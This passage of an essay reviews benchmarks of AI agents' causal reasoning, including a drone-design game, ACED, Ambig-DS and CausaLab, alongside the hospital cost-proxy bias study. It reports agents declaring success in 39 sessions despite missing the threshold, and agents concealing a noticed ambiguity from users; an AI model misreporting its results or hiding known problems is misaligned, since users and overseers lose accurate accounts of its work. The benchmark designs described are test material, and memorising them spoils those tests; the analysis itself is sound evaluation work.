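Each model played every scenario three times in an agentic mode, working in turns and explaining its reasoning before each action. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest average survival, at 68.0%, while the calculated optima range from 78% to 85%. Submitting the default design unchanged gives 49.0%, choosing the protection at random gives 52.0%, and protecting every part to the maximum gives 52.7%. A language model that analyses ten random batches without choosing any tests itself averages 57.5%. The two weakest agents, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, scored 50.0% and 49.5%, both below random choice.

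These averages combine very different results. The table below separates them, using the scores that the developers give for each scenario.

| Scenarios | Needed to win | Average of 30 models | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.5, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antenna (six) | 75% | 72% | 79% | 81% |
| Altitude and interference (six) | 75% | 63% | 70% | 68% |
| The same, with changed conditions (one) | 75% | 33% | 31% | 33% |
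| Noisy measurements and changed weather (one) | 55% | 25% | 27% | 24% |

The best agents did well on the antenna scenarios. Claude Opus 4.5 passed the threshold in five of the six, which contradicts a statement on the project page that every model falls below every scenario's threshold. The model's overall average is much lower, mainly because of the scenarios in the last two rows of the table, and would be 74.4% without them.

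The last two scenarios are doubtful measures of causal reasoning. In the weather scenario, the share of stormy flights drops from 70% in the tests to 30% in the final evaluation, and a different design becomes best. The standard instructions do not mention this change. An agent that learned correctly from its tests could therefore choose a design that suits only storms, which would fail in about 70% of the final flights and get a score like those in the table. In the scenario with changed conditions, every model scored between 31% and 35%, whatever its general ability. The models may all have made the same mistake, or the choice of design may have made little difference.

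The calculated optima are not true maximums either. Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 92.6% in one antenna scenario, well above the highest stated optimum, and with 3,000 drones the difference is too large to be luck. The published equations for these scenarios vary only the antenna's protection, so agents may also have gained from the other parts. The agents could therefore be further from the best possible design than the developers report.

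The clearest evidence about selection comes from pairs of scenarios that differ in whether the records are biased. The agents' average survival was 63.8% with biased records and 72.5% with balanced ones, a gain of 8.7 points. When the models had to submit a design by writing a single program, the gain was 7.2 points. The 1.5-point difference is too small to establish the developers' suggestion that biased records hurt agents more because they lead them to run poorly chosen tests, which then mislead them further. A more telling result is that agents with no records did about four points better than agents with biased ones, in both the antenna and the altitude scenarios. The biased records apparently did more harm than good, although the agents could have checked them with one test flight.

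More reasoning did not consistently improve scores. GPT-5.5 scored 66.8% at its standard setting, 67.8% at high effort and 65.4% at the highest. DeepSeek V3.2 scored 58.7% without extended thinking and 59.1% with it. OpenCode, a framework that lets a model write and run its own analysis programs and keep notes, helped more, raising the average score of five models from 60.5% to 67.4%.

Each model had three attempts per scenario, so small differences between models mean little. DeepSeek V4 Pro came first with 70.9% in an earlier set of results, CausalGame's *Leaderboard*, but scored 64.6% in the later set. The scores correlate only weakly with other benchmarks, such as coding tests. MBZUAI takes this as a sign that causal thinking is a largely separate ability, but noise may also help explain it. Scenario names leaked to agents in some early runs and raised survival in those runs by 18.5 points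 on average, but the reported results exclude this advantage.

### Finding the right setting and leaving it

Some agents found a good antenna setting and then abandoned it. The developers examined 504 agentic sessions on the antenna scenarios. In 9.7% of them, the agent tried a setting of 5 or less, which is in the best range, but submitted 10 or more. In one Claude Opus 4.5 session, 70% of drones survived at a setting of 5, but the agent then submitted 10. In another 12.5% of sessions, the agent moved towards the right setting but stopped between 6 and 10.

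Chance could explain part of this. If 60% of drones with a certain design survive in the long run, at least 75% of a batch of 20 will survive about one time in eight. An agent that flies ten such batches has a 74% chance of seeing at least one result that good. If it submits whichever design had the best batch, it may reject a better design that had less lucky batches.

An agent that understands why the antenna matters has a reason to distrust a lucky batch, and the results fit this idea. Among sessions with a test survival rate of 75% to 85%, those that earned credit for all parts of causal reasoning did 3.0 points better in the final evaluation than in the tests, while the others did 4.5 points worse. Few sessions earned that credit, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

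Other agents abandoned a good setting because they misread the evidence. MiMo-V2-Flash received records of 35 flights with the antenna's armour set to 5, and it could have won by submitting the recorded design unchanged. The records showed that the enemy hit drones only in light winds, when the antenna was likely to be intact. MiMo concluded that the antenna was too weak and raised its armour to 15, after which 9 of 20 drones survived. It then strengthened the camera and gun as well, and 12 of 30 survived. After these two bad results, MiMo adjusted the amount of armour without questioning whether armour helped. It settled on 10 for the antenna, and 53.2% of the final fleet survived.

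The developers also report that 74.4% of sessions tried no more than two values for at least one part, which they consider too little exploration. This is weaker evidence of bad method, because keeping the camera and gun constant while varying the antenna is a sensible way to find out what the antenna does.

### Can an agent succeed without understanding?

The developers conclude that high survival does not imply causal understanding. They base this on the agents' written explanations, which three language models marked out of 16 points. Causal reasoning accounts for 11 points: 5 for identifying the true mechanism, 4 for explaining why the misleading pattern is misleading, and 2 for a detailed explanation that could be tested. The other 5 points are for giving experimental evidence, admitting errors and clearly linking data to conclusions. An agent that finds the best design and documents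 its tests perfectly can therefore score no more than 5 out of 16 if it doesn't explain the mechanism.

On each of the three causal criteria, 5% to 7% of sessions earned full marks and 87% to 92% earned no marks. The three judges agreed less about these criteria than about the others. The reliability of their combined marks, where 1 is perfect, was 0.61 to 0.64 for the causal criteria and 0.85 to 0.89 for the rest. By a standard formula, a reliability of 0.62 for three judges combined corresponds to about 0.35 for a single judge.

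The developers attribute the lower reliability to the large number of zeros. Zeros do lower this measure, because it depends on how much the marks vary, but they can also conceal disagreement. Suppose two judges each give credit to 6 of 100 explanations, and only 3 of these are the same. The judges agree on 94 explanations, but on only 3 of the 9 that either of them credited. We can be fairly confident that these judges rarely gave credit, but less confident that they gave it to the right sessions. Any comparison between survival and understanding depends on those few sessions. Agreement among three language models also wouldn't reveal a mistake that all three make.

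Some of the zeros may be errors. In one of the three sessions whose marks the developers print as examples, the judge gave no credit for the causal mechanism because it had not received the description of the true mechanism. The judges were told to give no credit when evidence was insufficient, so a missing description would count against the agent. If this happened often, the share of zeros would be too high.

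The developers classify 68.4% of agentic sessions as "No Engagement", which they define as neither designing meaningful experiments nor identifying any causal mechanism. This is hard to reconcile with the marks, because about 71% of sessions earned at least partial credit for supporting their conclusions with experimental results. Many of the agents in this category must have run informative tests without explaining the mechanism, which is a less serious failure than not engaging at all.

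In the antenna scenarios, agents that understood more tended to achieve higher survival. The average credit for identifying the mechanism rose from 0.05 out of 1 in the sessions with the lowest survival to 0.42 in those with the highest, although many agents succeeded without giving the explanation. In the altitude scenarios, credit for causal reasoning was close to zero at every level of survival. Only two sessions reached the highest level there, which is too few to show much, and neither earned any credit.

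A baseline that involves no reasoning is better evidence that survival doesn't require understanding. It gives every part maximum protection and wins four of the six main altitude scenarios, with about 78% survival, because this happens to strengthen the shield. An agent could do the same out of general caution. Agents also declared success in 39 sessions where their designs had clearly missed the threshold. GLM-4.7 did so before seeing its final result of 50.1%.

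However, an agent that doesn't know the mechanism may still have found a causal effect. If it sets the antenna's protection to zero, sees more drones survive and repeats the test, it has good evidence that removing the protection helps. Doctors knew that aspirin relieved pain long before anyone knew how. Such an agent has audited the data even if its explanation never mentions signals, but it earns little credit for this under the marking scheme.

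Asking the agent for a prediction would test its understanding more directly than asking for an essay. The game could ask what share of drones would survive if there were no storms. In the invented example, nothing would destroy the antenna, so survival would be 30% with or without armour. An agent that understood the mechanism would predict a steep fall, but one that had only learned that zero is the best setting would probably expect 82% again.

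## Proxy outcomes: health cost in place of health need

Unlike the drone records, a table with a proxy outcome can mislead even when no case or value is missing. The standard example is an American algorithm for choosing patients who need extra care. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) had both the algorithm's predictions and the patients' medical records, so they could compare the outcome it predicted, health cost, with the one it was meant to capture, health need.

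### Equal scores, unequal illness

Health systems use such algorithms to choose patients for programmes that offer dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year. The one in the study used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs but not race, to predict each patient's total cost in the following year. At the hospital studied, patients in the top 3% of scores qualified automatically, and doctors considered others above the 55th percentile for enrolment.

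Obermeyer and colleagues compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients. At the 97th percentile of the algorithm's scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had more severe diabetes and higher blood pressure than White patients with the same score. Yet their costs were similar, averaging $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients in the top 5% of scores, so the algorithm predicted cost about equally well for both groups. The gap in health arose because Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Possible reasons include poor transport, work that leaves no time for appointments, distrust of the health system and discrimination.

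To estimate how this affected selection, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, until the next pair were equally ill. The share of Black patients in the selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. No real algorithm could be expected to reach 46.5%, because the swaps used each patient's actual illnesses in the year the algorithm had to predict.

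A more practical experiment changed only what the algorithm learned to predict. The researchers trained three new models on the same kind of data, again without race, and examined the 3% of patients whom each model scored highest:

| Outcome the model predicts | Share of all costs in this group | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
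| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the target nearly doubled the share of Black patients. The algorithm's manufacturer then repeated the main analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new target that combined health with cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

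Human review corrected little of the problem. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random among those with similar scores. Picking the patients with the most predicted illness at each score would have raised the share to 26.9%.

### A perfect prediction of the wrong outcome

Suppose an hour of care costs $100 and some patients receive only half the care they need. A patient's cost is then hours of care needed × share received × $100.

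| Patient | Care needed per year | Access (share received) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 hours | 100% | $5,000 |
| B | 40 hours | 100% | $4,000 |
| C | 70 hours | 50% | $3,500 |
| D | 60 hours | 50% | $3,000 |
| E | 5 hours | 100% | $500 |
| F | 4 hours | 50% | $200 |

If the programme has two places, a model that predicts every cost exactly will give them to A and B, although C and D need more care. The correlation between cost and need, the usual measure of a proxy, is still high at 0.81, mainly because E and F are healthy and cost little. The programme has to choose among the sick, so this correlation is a poor guide to whether cost will select the right patients.

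A model that predicts cost less accurately would do better here. A straight line fitted to predict cost from need alone would slope upwards and put C and D first. Adding information about access, such as the distance to the nearest clinic, would improve the cost predictions but push C and D back down. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* returns to the hospital case to investigate which risk factors a model should use when its target is biased.

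### Why the table looks sound

A cost column has no blanks or impossible values, unlike the damaged tables used in other tests, and each entry is what somebody actually paid. Testing the model on held-back patients doesn't reveal the gap between cost and need, because their rows contain the same proxy. Comparing average spending by race wouldn't have revealed it at this hospital either, because Black patients had more illnesses and so cost more overall, at $8,442 a year against $7,540 for White patients.

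To find the gap between cost and need, an analyst needs either a second measure of need or knowledge of how costs arise. The insurance claims included diagnoses, so an analyst could have counted each patient's illnesses and compared patients with equal costs. But diagnoses are also a proxy for need, because diabetes goes unrecorded in a person who never sees a doctor. Black patients made fewer outpatient visits than White patients despite being sicker, so the true difference in need between the two groups could be larger than the records show.

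Whether cost is the wrong target also depends on the purpose. For a hospital planning its budget, cost is the right target. Obermeyer and colleagues call the manufacturer's choice reasonable, since the programme partly aimed to save money, but point out that such programmes work mainly by preventing medical crises. An agent can't work out the purpose from the table, so it has to look in the request or ask the user.

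### Checks that statisticians propose

The hospital study used a simple check. If R is the score and H is a second measure of the true target, patients with the same score should have the same average H in every group:

E(H | R, Black) = E(H | R, White)

The algorithm passes this check when H is cost and fails it when H is the number of chronic conditions.

*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) proposes a test for cases where nobody can observe the true target. The analyst names one or more acceptable proxies and an outcome that the model should not predict, such as race. The test recalibrates the model's scores separately for each outcome, then measures the prediction errors. The model passes only if good statistical evidence shows that it predicts the acceptable proxies better than the outcome it should not predict. A failure is inconclusive because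 the sample may be too small.

Coston applied the test to a model that predicts law students' first-year grades from their admission test scores and earlier grades. The acceptable proxies were first-year grades, final grades and passing the bar exam. The model passed when gender was the forbidden outcome but failed when race was. For 91% of students, its error was smaller for race than for any of the acceptable proxies.

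That percentage probably exaggerates the problem, because 93% of the students in the data were white. A model that ignored the applicants and gave each of them a 93% chance of being white would have a log-loss of only 0.07 for every white student, compared with 0.69 for a coin-flip guess about whether a student's grades are above the median. A measure that doesn't depend on these proportions still supports Coston's concern. The model gives a randomly chosen white student a higher score than a non-white one 89% of the time, but it ranks a student with above-median first-year grades over one with below-median grades only 63% of the time.

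The test might not have exposed the hospital algorithm's flaw. The algorithm's scores revealed little about race, since the average percentile was 52 for Black patients and 50 for White patients. Cost was a poor proxy for health need, but the analyst might well have listed it as an acceptable one. Coston acknowledges this limit, citing re-arrest as a proxy for crime.

Meta's open-source package *proxymate* (Darmon, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tests the proxy itself, but it needs some cases for which both the proxy and the true outcome are known. It first checks whether those cases represent the whole population. It then checks whether the two outcomes agree for individual cases, whether they lead to the same overall estimate, and whether their relationship holds across settings such as different experiments.

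Meta used the package when it wanted to know how common scams were on a messaging platform. Experts had reviewed about 42,000 of more than a million accounts, and the company was considering three cheaper proxies: a larger human review and two classifiers based on language models. The experts had found scams in 31.9% of the accounts they reviewed, but those accounts came from a queue with too much flagged content. Reweighting them to resemble all accounts reduced the estimate to 3.0%. With the same weights, the proxies caught only 17% to 32% of the scams, and Meta rejected all three. (Meta altered the published figures for confidentiality but kept their relative sizes.)

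The case also shows why the order of the checks matters. A common correction subtracts the proxy's average error among the reviewed cases from its estimate for the whole population. For the larger human review, this would have given 10.7%, compared with 3.0% after reweighting, because the correction is reliable only if the reviewed cases are representative. The 3.0% is also uncertain, since the weights varied so much that a small part of the sample largely determined the result.

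### The surrogate trap

*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, October 2026) is a benchmark that includes a planted proxy problem. It simulates production systems whose output has fallen, such as a greenhouse with a poor harvest. In ACED-REPAIR, one part of the benchmark, an agent can run up to 15 experiments on about 25 controls before it recommends a repair. One of the nine kinds of problem is the surrogate trap, in which one control changes the reported outcome but not the true objective. In a greenhouse, such a control might raise the yield reading without increasing the crop.

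The agent never sees the true objective, but the simulator uses it to score the repair. To pass, a repair must achieve at least 90% of the improvement the best known repair would bring. If the true yield is 700 and the best known repair would raise it to 1,000, the agent's repair has to raise it to at least 970. Using only the false control would leave it at 700.

Claude Opus 5.5 repaired 72% of 60 such systems. GPT-6 Astra repaired 78% and GPT-6.1 Sol 72%, but these two models were tested on only six systems, three times each, so their scores differ by one run out of 18. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each scored higher on this kind of problem than on any of the other eight. The agents could not have recognised the false control by its name, because the benchmark assigns names to controls at random.

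However, an agent can pass without noticing the trap. A real repair normally raises the reported outcome too, so an agent that optimizes only the reported outcome may still find one. It can also add the false control to a real repair without losing marks, because that control doesn't affect the true objective. An agent may fail without falling into the trap if it sets the right control to the wrong level. Chen and colleagues don't report how often agents chose the false control. The prompt also describes the grading criteria, so the agents may have known that they weren't graded on the reported outcome.

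### Questioning a target that the user supplied

An agent asked to predict cost from the hospital's table has a harder task than the agent in the greenhouse, which can try other controls and find some that improve both the reading and the harvest. Improving the hospital model only brings its predictions closer to cost, so C and D stay below A and B however good the predictions become. The agent would have to doubt that cost measures need, look for a second measure and tell the user that predicting cost doesn't serve the request's purpose. That objection goes against its instructions, whereas ignoring a useless control is part of the greenhouse agent's assigned job.

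A direct test would give the agent a purpose and a target column that serves it badly. It would also need a version in which everyone has equal access to care, where an agent that objects to every cost column would raise a false alarm. Some versions should use an unfamiliar setting, because an agent may have read about the hospital algorithm. For instance, a bus company might use repair spending to find its most worn vehicles, although its poorer depots postpone repairs. Neither ACED nor the other works cited here include such a test.

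The closest test is *Ambig-DS* (Stoisser, Martell and colleagues, 2026), which examines what agents do when the target is unclear. One of its 51 target tasks originally asked the agent to predict the "count" column in bike rental data. *Ambig-DS* renamed that column "val_1", added an artificial column "val_2" with the same distribution of values, and asked the agent to predict "value". Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, trained on the wrong column in 39% to 63% of runs. A coin flip would also be wrong half the time, so the more serious failure is that the agents told the user about the ambiguity in at most 4% of their final answers, even though some had acknowledged it in their reasoning.

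The agents did much better when the researchers let them ask one question before starting, training on the wrong column in only 2% to 24% of runs. With a prompt that discouraged unnecessary questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro asked a question in 94% of the unclear tasks and none of the clear ones. But in these tasks, both rival columns were visible. In another 61 tasks, Stoisser and colleagues named the target but removed the measure of success from the instructions. With the same kind of prompt, GPT-5.4 never asked about the missing measure, and Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in only 5% of the tasks. A flawed target that the user has named is probably at least as easy to miss, because the instructions look complete and no rival column draws attention to the problem.

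## Finding a hidden cause by experiment

An agent often cannot tell from a table alone whether a correlation comes from a confounder, but it can test this directly if it can run experiments. In the Corr2Cause questions, for example, the same correlations could mean that A causes C, which causes B, or that C is a confounder that causes both A and B. Setting A ourselves would distinguish the two explanations, because B would change under the first but not the second.

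Roy and Parbhoo's method uses this principle but never runs an experiment. A language model proposes candidate causal graphs and then answers questions such as whether B would change if someone set A. A separate program gives more weight to the graphs that fit each answer. The model has only the original correlations, so its answer is a guess when they fit both explanations. The method beat fine-tuned models by an average of 24% on a new test with up to 24 variables. But every claim in that test is invalid, so a program that rejected every claim would get a perfect score.

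### The design of ACED-REPAIR

ACED-REPAIR, the benchmark that includes the surrogate trap, lets agents run experiments. It simulates production systems in ten settings, such as greenhouses, data centres and hospital wards. In each simulation, a hidden cause has reduced the system's output, and the agent reads a report listing the controls and 26 measurable signals. Some controls act on the cause, while others relieve a symptom, do harm or do nothing.

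The agent can measure 400 units, such as greenhouse plots, without changing their controls, or it can set any combination of controls on a new batch of 400. It is limited to 15 experiments and 32 turns. On each turn it sees only its own notes and the result of its last action, but it can run code on all the data collected so far.

The benchmark gives its variables realistic names but assigns their causal roles at random. In one greenhouse, the plants get water about 12 times a day when they need about 26, which causes a hidden nutrient problem and damages the leaves. In another, the watering control may do nothing. Gardening knowledge is therefore unreliable, and an agent that uses it may waste experiments on plausible controls that have no effect. The random roles also limit how much an agent can gain by recognizing a textbook problem. It may remember that correlations are often misleading,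 but it has to run tests to learn which ones are misleading in a particular greenhouse.

Agents do not always use the results of such tests. Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025), in *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, gave models randomised results and found that this hardly affected which experiments they chose next, because the models were relying mainly on prior knowledge. Newer models do respond to results. In *Biology-in-the-loop* (2026), all the models tested got worse at choosing genes for an experiment when they could not see which earlier choices had succeeded. Chan and Mora Jimenez (2026), in *Prior or Feedback?*, swapped the scores of settings that a model had already tried, and its next proposal changed in every case. This shows that the model responded to the scores, but not that its new proposals were better.

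ACED-REPAIR checks that the agent's repair achieves at least 90% of the best known improvement, and it also scores the agent's explanation. The agent must name a signal that marks the hidden cause, list the decoys (variables that correlate with the output only because of a confounder), and give the direction in which each effective control works. The explanation passes if its parts average at least 0.8 out of 1. If there is one effective control, the agent must get the marker and the direction right but can miss some decoys. Chen and colleagues count a world as accepted only if both the repair and the explanation pass.

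Since the agent has to submit a list of decoys, it knows that some correlations are misleading. Finding them is prompted detection.

### A correlation that points the wrong way

In the worlds with a confounded reversal, following the correlation would move a control in the wrong direction. In an invented example, half of a greenhouse's plots have vigorous seedlings and half have weak ones, but nobody recorded which. The staff water the vigorous plots 10 times a day and the weak ones 14 times. Each extra daily watering adds 20 grams to the weekly yield per square metre, up to 24 waterings a day, and each one beyond that reduces it by 20 grams.

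| Waterings per day | Vigorous plots | Weak plots | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or 14, as the staff choose | 800 g | 640 g | 720 g |
| 6 everywhere | 720 g | 480 g | 600 g |
| 18 everywhere | 960 g | 720 g | 840 g |
| 24 everywhere | 1,080 g | 840 g | 960 g |
| 28 everywhere | 1,000 g | 760 g | 880 g |

The agent starts by measuring the plots as they are. It cannot see which seedlings are weak, but it finds that plots with 14 waterings yield 160 grams less than plots with 10, so each extra watering seems to reduce the yield by 40 grams. If that were the true effect, cutting the waterings to 6 would raise the yield to 960 grams.

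The agent tries this on a fresh batch, and the average yield falls to 600 grams. The experiment exposes the confounding because the agent gives every plot the same amount of water, so watering no longer depends on the seedlings. Watering had appeared to reduce the yield, but it actually increases it. The agent then tries 18 waterings and gets 840 grams.

An agent that stopped at 18 waterings would have found the right control and the right direction, but its repair would fail. The best repair adds 240 grams to the original 720, so a passing one must add at least 216, and 18 waterings add only 120. The agent still has to test 24 and 28 waterings, and only a setting between about 23 and 25 passes. In the benchmark, it would also have to find the watering control among about 25 others.

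### Results by type of problem

Chen and colleagues tested 12 models on 54 worlds, six for each of the nine causal structures. Averaged over three runs, GPT-6 Astra's answers were accepted in 43% of worlds, GPT-6.1 Sol's in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5's in 17%. In single runs, Claude Sonnet 5.5 reached 13% and Claude Haiku 5.5 reached 11%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and the six open-weight models stayed below 4%. Scores can vary a lot between runs. Sol's were 43%, 22% and 31% on the same worlds.

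The next table shows how often the repair alone passed for each structure except the surrogate trap. As with the surrogate trap, the Opus 5.5 figures come from 60 worlds per structure and those for the GPT-6 models from only 18 runs.

| Structure | What the repair requires | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded chain | acting on an earlier cause, not on a variable that merely correlates with the output | 53% | 61% | 61% |
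| Selection | comparing experiments instead of trusting filtered records | 58% | 56% | 50% |
| Confounded reversal | moving a control against the correlation | 38% | 56% | 39% |
| Instrument only | finding the one control that reaches the hidden cause | 65% | 83% | 61% |
| Dose window | finding a level that is neither too low nor too high | 37% | 72% | 61% |
| Synergy pair | combining two controls that work mainly together | 3% | 61% | 50% |
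| Competing causes | fixing two independent causes | 2% | 6% | 0% |
| Hidden subgroup | treating two subgroups differently and fixing a second cause | 0% | 6% | 0% |

The agents repaired about half of the worlds with confounding or selection, but almost none with two independent causes or a hidden subgroup. If two causes each account for half of the loss, removing one recovers only 50% of the possible improvement, so an agent that stops after its first large gain will fail. The agents rarely recommended repairs for both causes.

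Hidden subgroups can mask a treatment's effect. Suppose a treatment adds 100 grams in half of the plots and removes 100 grams in the other half. The average doesn't change, so the treatment looks useless until the agent splits the results by the right signal. This resembles Simpson's paradox, because the overall figure hides what happens within the groups. Opus 5.5 found the exact policy for the subgroups in three worlds, but each time it left out the repair for the second cause.

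An agent can repair a world without recognising a confounder. Chen and colleagues wrote a script that measures the system once, ranks the controls by their correlation with the output, tests the top three in both directions, and then searches for the best dose of one or two. It repaired just over half of the 54 worlds, nearly as many as GPT-6 Astra, which repaired 53%. On the full set of 540 worlds, the script repaired 53% and Opus 5.5 repaired 37%. The script repaired no world with competing causes or hidden subgroups. It does not represent confounding, but it copes with a reversed correlation because it always tries both directions. The repair rate therefore mainly measures how well an agent searches. An agent's explanation, on which the script did poorly, is better evidence of whether it knew which correlations were misleading.

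Older models did even worse against a simple procedure in a similar test. Deb, Shah and Krishnan (2026), in *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark*, asked agents to reconstruct a causal graph from a few dozen records and a handful of experiments. A standard algorithm with a simple rule for choosing experiments scored 43 out of 100, compared with 32 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 23 for GPT-5.4 and 24 for a graph drawn at random. Sonnet 4.6 scored higher, at 36, when it could not run experiments. The test has no hidden confounders, so the agents could have done better by choosing and interpreting the experiments well.

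### Where the investigations stop

The simulator can grade every combination of controls that an agent tries, whether or not the agent recommends it. Chen and colleagues used this to trace how far each investigation got. They credited an agent with testing an effective control only if it changed that control without changing any others. The percentages below come from each model's first run on the 54 worlds.

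| Model | Tested an effective control | Tested it in the helpful direction | Tried a working repair | Recommended a working repair | Also explained the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 94% | 89% | 50% | 50% | 41% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 91% | 87% | 44% | 50% | 43% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 67% | 63% | 33% | 33% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57% | 54% | 6% | 2% | 2% |

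Misleading correlations explain only a small part of the GPT-6 models' failed repairs. Astra failed in 27 worlds but missed the helpful direction in only about six, so at least 21 of its failures had another cause. Astra's and Sol's failed answers most often lacked a second control or the right dose. Gemini 3.1 Pro tested a helpful change in more than half of the worlds but almost never turned it into a working repair.

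Opus 5.5 often failed at an earlier step, testing an effective control in the helpful direction in only 44% of worlds. Some of these failures probably came from trusting a confounded correlation, which would fit its low score on reversals. But an agent can also miss this step by picking the wrong controls from a long list or by always changing several at once, and these errors look the same in the trace as a failure to suspect bias.

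Once agents had tried a working repair, they recommended it in 95% of cases across all models. However, only 55% of the working repairs came with an acceptable explanation. In the rest, agents named the wrong marker, missed decoys or gave a control the wrong direction. They may therefore find it harder to recognise misleading correlations than to avoid the damage. The paper doesn't report the three kinds of error separately, so it is unclear how many of the failed explanations concerned confounding.

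Some models also had trouble keeping notes. When Chen and colleagues gave agents the whole history on every turn, Astra's repair rate rose from 50% to 65%, though some of that gain could be chance, and Opus 5.5's rose from 39% to 52%. Sol and Haiku showed no clear change. A larger budget also seemed to help Opus 5.5, whose acceptance rate rose from 17% to 30% when it had 30 experiments instead of 15.

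### Changing one thing at a time

A second benchmark also suggests that agents have more difficulty collecting good evidence than interpreting it. In *Causal Discovery Bench*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) asked agents to find the direct causes of an outcome and gave the variables meaningless names. To test for a direct cause, an experiment has to change one variable and hold the others fixed. For example, if fertiliser increases growth only by lengthening the roots, changing the fertiliser will not affect growth when root length is held fixed.

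Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified exactly the right causes in 14 of 15 cases when the researchers supplied experiments that held the other variables fixed, and in 9 of 15 when the experiments let those variables change. When it had to choose its own experiments, it did not hold the other variables fixed in any of 15 attempts, even though the researchers had shown it the causal graph and asked only for the sizes of the effects.

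Liu and colleagues attribute 94% of the errors they could trace in their main setting to poor experimental design. This probably understates the role of analysis. The benchmark has no hidden variables, so an agent could also find the direct causes by running a regression on ordinary records. In 80% of the relevant runs, agents had collected enough records to do this but didn't.

A written five-step procedure helped three models that had never run a controlled experiment. With it, they ran about three to five per attempt and identified all the causes in 87%, 73% and 40% of cases. GPT-6 Astra ran controlled experiments without being told to and was right every time. Two other models also did so unprompted but reached only 60% and 53%, so running controlled experiments is not enough on its own to identify all the causes reliably.

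Agents also stop too early. In *CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), agents experimented on a simulated crystal and then predicted the behaviour of another. They left about half of the available experiments unused, in both successful and failed runs. In the failed runs, the agent's final theory often contradicted data it had already collected. Asking GPT-5-mini to check its theory against those data before answering raised its accuracy from 48% to 60%. A correct prediction didn't guarantee a correct theory. From records alone, GPT-5.2 predicted 92% of the second crystals correctly but scored only 0.47 out of 1 for its causal graph. When it could also run experiments, it predicted only 80% correctly, but its graph score rose to 0.80.

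### When the question names the comparison

ACED-QUERY, the other part of ACED, gives the agent a specific question to answer. Its simpler questions include whether one variable affects another. The agent can request ordinary records or experimental data, but it has to answer within four turns. Nine of the 17 models answered at least 96% of these questions correctly with at least one version of the agent software.

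The harder questions ask for all the causes or effects of a variable, or for a decision, such as choosing a treatment that improves one outcome without harming another. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 94% on these questions, Claude Sonnet 5.5 91% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 90%. Without any data, the models scored between 38% and 58% on a larger set of similar questions. The variable names seem to help little with guessing. In a separate check on questions about causal structure, Opus 5.5 guessed correctly 45% of the time with the names and 44% when codes replaced them.

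Gemini 3.1 Pro therefore did very well when the question named the comparison but almost never repaired a failing system. The wording of the task explains only part of the gap between the two suites. ACED-QUERY also has no hidden variables and no continuous doses to adjust, and it favors cautious agents on its list questions, because the correct answer to seven of the ten is an empty list.

The GPT-6 models show the opposite pattern. They lead on ACED-REPAIR, but their scores on the harder ACED-QUERY questions depend heavily on the agent software:

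| Model | No code | Code, single prompt | Code, separate stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 64% | 77% | 41% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 63% | 77% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 83% | 86% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83% | 79% | 90% |

Chen and colleagues don't explain why the GPT-6 models trail here, but the four-turn limit is a plausible reason. They note that some models lose accuracy when writing code uses up their turns. The GPT-6 models are unlikely to misunderstand basic causal questions, because with code and a single prompt they answered 94% and 92% of the simpler ones correctly. These scores fell to 62% and 66% with separate stages for planning, analysis and interpretation.

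Rejected requests may have made this worse. A language model translates each request for data into a command, and a request that it can't translate still uses up a turn. It accepted 94% of requests from Claude models but 79% from the others. At those rates, a non-Claude model that makes three requests has about a 50% chance of losing at least one turn, compared with 17% for a Claude model. Gemini's high score shows that rejections don't affect all non-Claude models equally, and the paper gives no separate rejection rate for the GPT-6 models. ACED-REPAIR allows 32 turns, so a few rejected requests would matter much less there.

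## Recognising that an effect cannot be estimated

Experiments can expose a hidden confounder, but many analysts have only records of what people chose to do. Sometimes they should conclude that the effect cannot be estimated from those records. An effect is identifiable if someone could compute it from an unlimited sample of the available kind of data, given the causal assumptions. If an effect is not identifiable, collecting more of the same data won't help, as in the income survey.

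### Irrigation on unmeasured soil

*CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) tests whether agents recognise when an effect cannot be estimated. In one of its invented stories, farmers receive a subsidy for irrigating their land. They irrigate if the subsidy is large enough and the soil is permeable enough to absorb the water. Irrigation increases soil erosion, while permeable soil reduces it. Nobody measured the soil's permeability, so it is a hidden confounder.

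Suppose the story applies to four equally large groups of fields, with these invented averages for erosion in tonnes per hectare:

| Soil (not recorded) | Subsidy | Irrigated | Erosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permeable | large | yes | 5 |
| Permeable | small | no | 2 |
| Impermeable | large | no | 6 |
| Impermeable | small | no | 6 |

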